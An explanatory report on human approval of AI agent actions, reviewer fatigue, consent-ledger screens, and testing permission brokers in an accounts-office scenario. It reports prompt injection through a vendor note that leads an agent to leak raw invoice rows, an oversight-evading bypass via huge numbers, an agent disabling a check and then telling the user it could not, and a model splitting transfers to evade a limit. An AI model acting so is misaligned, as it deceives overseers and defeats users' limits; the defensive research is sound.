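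Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, such as Python, so they allow almost anything the agent might run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

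An approval rate can't show how many dangerous calls people miss, because nobody knows how many there were. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

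The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a reviewer model decides, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Adding a reviewer who behaved like these testers would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

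The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a programmer at work. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may also take more care than usual. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product that did better. The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval by hand doesn't work, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

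People do better when they are looking for threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew it was a test. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three. Just over a third of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. The commands and the people differed from those in Anthropic's experiment, so the rarity of threats in that experiment explains only part of the gap between the two results.

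### What a year of prompts would catch

Suppose the accounts assistant asks for approval 40 times a day, or 10,000 times in a year of 250 working days, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. If the staff catch dangerous requests at the testers' average rate, the number they stop in a year is:

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.136 ≈ 1.4

The other eight or nine dangerous requests go through. At ten seconds a prompt, the staff spend 28 hours a year on approvals, or about 20 hours for each dangerous request they stop. If they refuse 3% of requests, as Claude Code users do, only one or two of their 300 refusals are of dangerous requests, so they will learn from experience that refusing is rarely worthwhile. If they are as tired as the testers were after 50 prompts, they stop only one dangerous request every two years.

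Suppose fixed rules settle 9,900 of the requests and send the finance manager the other 100, which include eight of the ten dangerous ones. In the same 28 hours, the manager can spend 17 minutes on each. Catching two of the eight would beat the first arrangement. But the result depends on which requests the rules send. If they sent only one of the ten dangerous requests, the manager could stop at most one.

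### Habituation

Researchers knew about this problem long before AI agents. Habituation means that people respond less to a signal the more often they encounter it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) cites a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted consent boxes that looked like familiar boilerplate, and a 2012 study in which few Android users noticed or understood the permission screens. But a large 2013 field study of browser warnings found that their effect depended strongly on their design.

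Work on industrial automation points to a related cause. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with monitoring, the part of the job they do worst.

Programmers describe the same experience with agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about a third said they skim the requests, about a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approve by default. People may understate such habits when reporting on themselves.

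Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. The warning applies to any system that learns from past answers. If the accounts software turned a tired manager's last 50 approvals into a standing permission, it would keep allowing actions that the manager may never have properly considered.

Less scrutiny can also be reasonable. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents wrote for open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Over the same months, approvals of code written by people in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation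 fits the pattern best, but they did not measure the code's quality. The agents were updated during the period and may have written better code, which would deserve more approvals and need fewer comments.

### Whether standing rules help

People who tire of answering approval requests could decide in advance. Yan tested this with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

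One group approved or denied every action. In another group, a model let some actions run and passed the rest to the participant. The last group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approval of each action | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
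| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the software asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules got the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32 points. Their 14.5-point gap with the model-review group was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. We can also learn little about the model's judgment from the model-review figure, because the model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, who then approved nearly half of them.

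The rules had so little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which sent the decision back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping any required work. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". By the study's counts, if all 35 had chosen "never" there and changed nothing else, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach instead of 40%. The participants couldn't have known this in advance, and the 16 "never" rules they did write blocked 11 required actions in other categories.

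It is not clear why the people with rules approved more when the software asked. They saw prompts only where they had chosen "ask", so the answers leave out people who had chosen "never" for a request and might have refused it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group also blocked less overreach in total. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a system protects people.

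Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone to bring it closer in size to the others. The result does not depend on the later recruits, because among the 94 valid participants from before they joined, the rules group blocked 25 points less overreach than the group that approved each action, though only 16 of those 94 wrote rules.

The day was also a simulation in which nobody could lose money or data, and "overreach" meant only that an action went beyond the assigned task, so not every approval was a mistake. In the first group, 30 of 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome. Approvals that went against a participant's stated wishes are harder to defend. Before the day began, participants said how they wanted the assistant to handle some of the same actions. In the rules group, the software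 later made 56 requests to take an overreach action that the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Even an attentive reviewer can approve the wrong action if the request leaves out important details. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has permitted the email tool and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would give the auditor the raw rows, which the user had ruled out.

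Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action that is permitted by itself completes a workflow the user forbade. A payment to a banned recipient is a local violation because the reviewer can see it from the call alone. To recognize a cumulative violation, the reviewer has to connect the call with earlier steps and the user's original restriction.

A broker that judges each call separately has the same weakness as a reviewer who sees each call separately. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) tested several checks on 48 purpose-built workflows. A list of permitted actions with no memory of earlier ones let 33 workflows reach a forbidden state. A check on the final state detected all 33, but only after the damage was done. A check that considered the history let none through. The count of 33 reflects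 how the workflows were built and does not estimate how often such failures happen in practice.

### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues designed a screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It displays the user's original restriction verbatim. Below that, it lists the tool, the file and the recipient as recorded by software rather than as described by the agent. Directly above the buttons, it shows the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. In the auditor example, it shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the proposed email would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind each statement. The screen does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the restriction.

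They compared this screen with three others. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each used one of the four screens to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
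| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, composed into a consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the relevant facts. The last two screens differed only in how they arranged those facts, so comparing them tests whether composing a consequence helps. After adjustment, the composed version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may make no difference to approvals. There is somewhat better evidence that it saves time, as decisions were about five seconds faster than with the log.

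A single statement also failed to convey violations that depended on several linked steps. People approved seven of 30 such unsafe requests with either screen.

These reviewers had an easier task than the finance manager. They made only 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe, so they had little chance to get used to approving. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe, people might stop reading the consequence statement, as they do with other prompts. Reviewers also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with each addition, so part of the gain may come from people rejecting more requests overall.

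### The monitor behind the screen

Software has to work out the consequence before the screen can show it. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built records every call the agent makes, with its arguments and effects. When the agent writes a file, the monitor links the file to everything the agent read to produce it. In the auditor example, this links `report.csv` to the raw invoice rows. A genuine summary would also come from those rows, so the monitor also has to check how the agent derived the file from them. Before a consequential action, it compares the result with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown". It makes no calls to a language model and typically takes 24 milliseconds.

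Of 120 test cases with a violation, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 harmless cases, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. It found 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. When Hossain and colleagues removed its record of earlier steps, it found 20% of cumulative violations.

They also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. An agent based on Llama-3.1-8B then carried out an unsafe action in six of 120 runs with malicious instructions, down from 52. An agent based on Qwen3-8B, another small model, did so in seven, down from 58. But each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. People in the user study approved 24% of unsafe requests even with the best screen, while the monitor let through 5% or 6%. The two tests used different cases, so these figures are not directly comparable.

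The monitor did worse against attacks adapted to it, and when it could not see every event. With some events missing, it found 64% of cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" result then reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the "unknown" cases to a person, stating which evidence is missing, and letting software decide the rest.

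### Where the facts should come from

People who read a consequence statement rely on whoever wrote it, which is another reason to build the approval screen from the broker's data rather than the agent's description. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends checking an agent's summaries against the raw record of its actions, because the two can differ. If the screen includes the agent's reason for the payment, it should label that reason as the agent's claim.

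The broker's statement can also be wrong, and if it is confidently worded, it could mislead a reviewer who would have found the error in the log. Hossain and colleagues therefore designed the screen to link each statement to its evidence, but they have not yet tested whether people notice when a statement is false.

A command that runs a project's scripts may have effects that nobody knows beforehand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for a decision.

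Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, asks for the user's approval after the agent has done its work. The agent works on a provisional version of the user's files. When it finishes, the user sees which files it added, changed or deleted, and keeps or discards the result. YoloFS still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone.

In tests on 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed about the same share of the tasks either way. In 11 other tasks, an ordinary command secretly destroyed files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them, but in the other three it took the damage for normal behavior, and the changes remained provisional. A script gave the user's answers in these tests, so they don't show whether a person would have spotted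 the problem in those three. The approach also can't cover payments, because the office can't keep a payment provisional once the bank has sent the money.

### Plans and single actions

Asking about a plan interrupts the user less often than asking about every step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that prompts about plans and file edits tend to give the most information, while most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. The 39% rejection rate suggests people engage with plans, though it can't show whether they would notice a harmful one.

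A plan also leaves out important details, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument. The plan "pay this week's approved invoices" reads the same whether or not one account number is wrong. The office could ask the clerk to approve the plan, let the broker check each payment against the register and the plan, and ask the manager only about payments that raise a question neither can settle.

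Asking for approval only at the end does not work for long tasks. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most current agents work from start to finish, and the user then inspects the result. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in that study preferred to confirm intermediate steps, since one early error can spoil everything after it.

### Writing the request

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists what a request to a person should contain: the outcome at stake, a question that the person can answer in one line, the available options, a recommendation, and the reason the system can't decide by itself. For a payment to Brandt Paper, the broker might write:

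> Pay €14,000 to Brandt Paper for an open invoice?
>
> The supplier's account number changed two days ago, and nobody has recorded a call to confirm it. The office may not be able to recover the money once the bank has sent it.
>
> You can pay, refuse, or hold the payment until someone has called the supplier.

The second paragraph explains why the manager is seeing this request when other payments went through. It also covers reversibility, which Salerno and colleagues want permission prompts to show because people already consider it when deciding. The option to hold the payment matters because a manager who can only pay or refuse may pay to keep the supplier happy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the similar point that a reviewer who can't reject work, ask for evidence or narrow its scope is accountable for it without controlling it.

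It should also be clear what a refusal rules out. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued using a different method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method was consistent with the refusals. A prompt could offer "not this way" and "do not do this at all" as separate answers, and the broker could enforce the second as a rule for the rest of the session.

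The example leaves out the recommendation because people may follow it without thinking. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* describes a 2021 experiment in which people relied less on an AI system's mistaken advice if they had to decide before seeing it, but they preferred designs without that requirement. Designs that make people decide first don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three versions failed to reduce bias in judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

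Adding an explanation is no more reliable. In five studies with 731 people, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. The office can apply this by making the check easy. So that the manager can't complete it by habit, the screen could show the supplier's old telephone number and an empty box for the account number, and reveal the proposed account number only after the manager has typed in what the supplier read out.

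A reviewer's activity and confidence are poor signs that they have reviewed an action properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the output but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a redesigned display of an agent's steps made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suspect that a column of green check marks contributed. Check marks beside "supplier known", "amount matches" and "invoice open" could reassure the finance manager in the same way, even if the account were fraudulent.

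### How many requests a person can handle

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled what happens when an agent's software sends more and more actions to one reviewer. The model assumes that the chance of catching a dangerous action at the *n*th review is:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *C* is the number of reviews a person can do before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, then gets steadily worse, and catches one in five from the 65th review onward.

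Turan applied this to 125 actions, most of them hard to judge. A language model and some fixed rules had scored the actions for risk. Sending the riskiest 64% to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous actions through. Sending all 125 let 57% of the dangerous actions through, because the extra requests tired the reviewer.

An attacker could exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of succeeding. When it sent 26%, the chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions.

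Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and the conclusion that more review can be worse depends on that assumption. Anthropic's testers got worse with repetition, which supports the direction of the curve. But they caught only about 17% of dangerous commands when fresh, whereas Turan's model starts with a perfect reviewer. A real office may gain less from a short queue than Turan's model predicts, unless it also improves the requests.

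*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Waiting is inconvenient, but without a limit, reviewers handle the extra requests by reading less of each one. The same source recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and having people review actions that are novel, irreversible or high in impact.

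Other designs reduce the number of questions without removing the user's control. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. Yan also suggests proposing narrower rules after repeated answers, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. The user would have to confirm each rule, which helps to some extent to keep approvals given out of fatigue from becoming standing permissions.

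### Decisions to keep away from a tired reviewer

For some actions, it is better to automatically refuse than to ask for approval. If one click can unlock a change to a supplier's bank details, an attacker can keep producing requests until someone clicks. Repeated requests can't get past a fixed refusal. It also protects people from decisions they would regret. Of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed about permissions, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give one full administrative control of their machine. Yan's participants often approved things they had ruled out that same day, so people may not keep to their own limits unless the system enforces them.

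The case for refusing an action is strongest when software can recognize it reliably, ordinary work rarely needs it, and a mistake would be serious or permanent. Changes to bank details meet all three conditions, but a €14,000 payment does not, because the office makes such payments regularly and only some are suspicious. If the office refused them all, staff would look for a way around the broker.

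Refusal also causes problems when a rule's author misjudges what people need. Yan's participants, for example, blocked 11 required actions. And some decisions need a person, however poorly people perform in experiments. Unlike a tester facing a fifty-first prompt, a finance manager who opens an administrative session to change one supplier's account has chosen when to decide, has one decision to make, and can phone the supplier for information that neither the agent nor the broker has.

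## Testing whether the checks work

Someone has to test the broker before the accounts office relies on it. The tester needs a copy of the system with invented suppliers and accounts, because some of the tests are supposed to change those records. If a forbidden change does not happen, that alone does little to prove that the broker works, because the tool may have been broken or the model may never have attempted the change.

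### Making each forbidden change succeed first

The tester first switches the check off, sends the call that changes Brandt Paper's account number, and confirms that the new number appears in the supplier register. If the change fails even with the check off, a later failure with the check on wouldn't show that the check works.

Before calling any model in their study of agents that edit their own settings, Hossain and Mahmud checked that each of the six protected settings could be changed. A script wrote each setting to a scratch copy of the configuration file, using a version of the tool without the containment floor, and read the value back. All six writes worked. The researchers would have excluded any setting that failed, so that they didn't mistake a broken test for restraint by the model.

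A real model may not attempt the forbidden change during a test, so some tests should use a scripted model instead. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes tests of Crewroom, Joshi's desktop program for running agents. Many of them replace the model with a script that returns prewritten replies. Such a script can request the forbidden change every time, so the test reaches the broker. It can't reproduce a real model's habits, so the tester also needs tests with a real model.

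Joshi also plants small mistakes in a copy of the program to see whether the tests fail. Swapping the order of two results made 20 test cases fail. If no test fails after a mistake is planted, that suggests a test is missing. In the accounts office, the tester could delete the rule that blocks payments to accounts outside the register and confirm that a test then fails.

### Counting attempts as well as outcomes

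Dispach, the runtime that Hossain and Mahmud studied, comes with a test in which an agent reads six hostile web pages. Three runs on two models each resulted in 0 of 6 harmful writes. But the models never attempted a harmful write, so the software never consulted the check, and the results would have been the same without it.

Recording attempts and outcomes separately gives four possible results:

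| Attempts recorded | Forbidden changes made | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The test did not exercise the check |
| Some | None | The check, or something after it, stopped the changes |
| Some | Some | The check let changes through |
| None | Some | The agent used a route that the recorder does not cover |

A check also appears more useful when the agent attempts more violations. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) examined a gate that compares calls with the recorded state of the task. Between 3% and 24% of episodes contained a violation that the gate could catch, depending on which of four models ran the agent. A company that tests its broker with a model that rarely attempts violations, then switches to one that attempts them more often, will depend on the broker much more than the test suggested.

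Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for counting the forbidden tool calls it makes. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, used a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. Llama 3.1 never broke the rules in text-only tests. With a payment tool and tasks that involved arithmetic, it attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the software blocked such calls, and completed one in 41% of cases when the software allowed them.

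Yu and colleagues conclude that blocking hides many attempts. This is true of any test that counts only completed transfers, but the two percentages come from separate runs in which the model sometimes acted differently. When asked to move $2,000, it tried a single transfer in the blocked version and made two $1,000 transfers in the other, although the bank's rules forbade splitting. A tester who counts only single transfers above the limit would miss the split transfers.

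### Varying the requests and including ordinary work

Someone who writes both the rules and the tests is likely to use the same words in each. A written prohibition can then pass the tests but fail in use. Both prompts in Hossain and Mahmud's study would have done so, because each stopped only requests phrased in its own terms. Rewording the prohibition does not solve this, so the tester has to vary the requests. If the office's instructions forbid changing "bank details", the test requests should include "pay Brandt at its new bank" and "stop their payments bouncing". A colleague who has not read the rules could write some of the requests. Fixed rules do not take the request as input, but varied wording still helps to test them because it leads the model to propose different calls.

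The tests also need legitimate tasks that must succeed, because a broker that refused everything would pass every test so far. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. On simulated retail tasks, the gate reduced violations from 188 to 40 over 456 simulations, while the agent's changes to records fell only from 1.34 to 1.28 per simulation. On airline tasks, changes fell from 1.41 to 0.46 per simulation, but two thirds of the changes made without the gate were violations, and the agent passed more tasks with it. A tester should therefore count completed tasks as well as actions, since a drop in actions doesn't by itself show that the gate is blocking legitimate work.

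Joshi describes a security change that hid files containing credentials. The change passed a security review that measured only what it blocked. A later test of ordinary work showed that an agent working in a subfolder could no longer read a settings file its project needed. Joshi's remedy is to run a fixed set of ordinary tasks after every security change.

The approval screen needs both kinds of test too. Several of Joshi's would suit the accounts office:

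- Stop the agent while an approval request is open, then press "Allow". The software should refuse the late answer.
- Open two requests, answer the second, then send the same answer again. The first should stay open, and the repeated answer should have no effect.
- Save a permission for one exact command to run outside the sandbox, then change one character of the command. The software should ask again.
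- Try to write to the file of saved permissions with every file tool and from the command line, in every mode. Every attempt should fail.

### Reading files, logs and requests

An agent's reply is not a reliable record of what it did. In one of Hossain and Mahmud's runs, the agent switched off a check and then told the user that it could not do so. Hossain and Mahmud therefore used the arguments that reached the tool to identify what the agent attempted, and the saved file to determine the outcome. Commey likewise tested attacks by checking whether a secret had reached an outside service.

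A tool's reply can be wrong as well. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that a tool in MedAgentBench, a set of medical tasks for agents, reports success without writing anything. In AgentDojo, a car-rental tool leaves the end time out of the stored booking but includes it in the success message. No AgentDojo task uses that tool, so the fault did not affect scores, but it shows why the tester should open the supplier register instead of trusting a message that the update worked.

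The tester should also record exactly what the software sends to the model. Hossain and Mahmud did this by routing the traffic through a logging proxy, and found a defect in Dispach that was not visible in the transcripts. Dispach built each input from its fixed instructions, the history and the user's current message, in that order. It added each tool call and result to the history while the agent worked, so from the second model call onward, the user's message came after the actions the agent had taken in response to it.

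It looked to the model as if someone had made the change before the user asked for it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 told the user so in 23 of 36 replies, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 4 of 36. The study's main model never mentioned the order of events. A separate benchmark of the same runtime exposed the defect when models repeated calls they had already completed, which in an accounts office could mean paying an invoice twice.

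The developers fixed the order in October 2026, along with four default settings. The share of benchmark runs that passed rose from 70% to 94% with one model and from 50% to 91% with another. Hossain and Mahmud did not isolate how much of the increase came from fixing the order. Such a defect affects models differently, so a comparison of two models may partly measure how well each works with faulty software.

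### Running one policy at several places

If a company checks tool calls in several places, such as a tool gateway and the network, the same rule should produce the same decision in each. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested this on Oathpost, a system Shaw built. Oathpost can intercept a call in the agent's own code, in a gateway in front of a tool server, in a network proxy, or in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. All four send a description of the call to one decision service, which applies the policy and logs the result.

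Shaw took the system's own 186 test cases and generated 1,360 more with unusual values, such as huge numbers, look-alike characters and odd spellings of network addresses. The test compared the outcome at the other three places with the outcome in the agent's own code.

| Place | Cases compared | Different decisions | Cases with no decision | Cases the test could not send this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
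| Tool gateway | 345 | 0 | 0 | 1,195 |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 0 | 0 | 367 |
| Coding agent's hook | 347 | 0 | 5 | 1,188 |

The decisions never differed in 1,865 comparisons, which is unsurprising because one service makes them all. In five cases, however, the hook failed before requesting a decision from that service. Each call contained a whole number with a magnitude of at least 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion). The hook first measured the call's size with a component that rejects such numbers, and it treated the resulting error as a sign that the call was too large.

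The hook then followed its setting for calls without a decision. Under the strict setting, it refused the call but logged no decision. Under the default, it did not stop the call or log a decision, but only increased a counter. An attacker who controlled the agent could therefore avoid the policy by adding one huge number to a call. Shaw showed this with the hook alone and did not test whether a real coding agent's own permission checks would then stop the call.

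The missing cases in the table's last column limit what the agreement proves. Most of those for the gateway and hook came from how Shaw set up the test, but one gap can affect a real deployment. If a gateway has no rules for finding a call's network destination, the decision service treats the destination rule as not applicable and allows the call, even when the policy permits only listed destinations. The tester therefore has to confirm that each rule can refuse a call everywhere the company relies on it.

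Shaw also broke the interception points on purpose. In 217 cases, the faulty code dropped the call's arguments before requesting a decision. In 97 of them, the decision stayed the same, and only comparing the recorded request with the original call exposed the fault. Similarly, a broker that lost the account number would still correctly refuse a payment above the daily limit, so a test that checked only the refusal would pass.

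Oathpost's decision service runs two versions of the rules and gives no answer if they differ on which rules a call breaks. Shaw made 350 small changes to the two versions and the code they share. Of the 343 changed programs that loaded, 66% made the versions give different results, while 25% passed every test, including some whose behavior had not changed. A mistake in the shared code can make both versions give the same wrong answer. Tests caught five such mistakes only because a person had written down the correct decision for a test case, so agreement between two checks can't replace known correct answers.

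### What a result of zero shows

Suppose a reviewer model stops every attack in a test. If each attack has a true chance *p* of succeeding, the probability of no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) notes that ten clean trials aren't enough to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. Clean trials are also weak evidence about an agent if a human reviewer has already removed its mistakes.

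The formula gives a bound of 0.4% for the 720 failed injection attempts against Claude Code. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and counting each scenario only once raises the bound to about 4%. An office that faced 200 such attacks a year could expect up to about one success under the first bound and about eight under the second.

Repeated runs usually resemble each other without being identical. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction for *m* runs per scenario with a correlation of *ρ* between them:

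effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

*ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated workplaces, found a correlation of 0.48 between repeated trials of a task. If the same value applied to the injection test, its 720 runs would be equivalent to about 135 independent runs, and the bound would be roughly 2%. This estimate is rough because the correlation comes from a different test, and Kaur recommends modeling the dependence directly. A simpler practice is to report the bound under both extreme assumptions. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) does this for its own result of zero, giving a bound of 4.95% if the individual results are independent and 11.29% if only the tasks are.

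These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones tested. As Kaur explains, a clean result on one kind of case sets no limit on another, and a real attacker can look for a kind that the testers left out. Even for the kinds tested, showing that fewer than one in 1,000 attacks succeeds takes about 3,000 independent trials with no successes.

A score of zero also needs a comparison with a system known to be vulnerable. Anthropic reported a 0.09% success rate without a reviewer. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, so a reviewer that did nothing could easily have scored zero too.

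The bound matters much less for a refusal written in code. Models attempted a protected write in 65 of the cases run with the containment floor, and none succeeded, so the formula gives a bound of about 4.5%. The floor compares the name of a setting with a list, so it can't randomly let through 4.5% of identical calls. Sending the same call another thousand times would add almost no evidence. Repetition helps mainly where timing matters, such as when two requests try to use one approval at the same moment.

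For checks written in code, the tester has to establish whether the list includes every critical setting, whether the comparison handles every spelling, and whether every route to the setting passes through the check. *guardscope* (2026) measured coverage of routes by comparing the records of several controls with what the operating system's kernel observed. Of 15 paths that an agent's action could take, five bypassed every type of control except one in the kernel itself. Joshi generates tests from the program's own list of tools, so a new tool fails the tests until someone declares how the program should check it. A single bypass disproves a claim that code always refuses a change, but a reviewer model that misses one attack in 1,000 may still be worth using.

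### An acceptance checklist

Joshi counts a checklist item as met only if there is a test to show for it. By that standard, Joshi's own program met 11 of 30 items, failed 14 and had no test for the other five. The accounts office could require the following before it relies on the broker, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, a tool or a rule:

1. In the test copy, every forbidden change succeeds with the check off.
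2. With the check on, a scripted model attempts each change through every tool that could make it, and the stored records stay the same.
3. Deleting any one rule makes at least one test fail.
4. Tests with real models report attempts and completed changes separately, and include requests by someone who has not read the rules.
5. A fixed set of ordinary tasks succeeds, including a €4,200 payment without approval and a €14,000 payment with it.
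6. An approval fails if the amount, account or requesting agent changes, or if someone uses it twice.
7. Logs of the model's input show messages in the right order, and logs of the broker's input contain every argument of the original call.
8. Each rule refuses a bad call at every place where the office relies on it. A call still fails if its values are malformed or the decision service is down.
9. For each reviewer model, the results state the number of scenarios, the runs per scenario, both bounds, and how many attacks succeeded without the reviewer.
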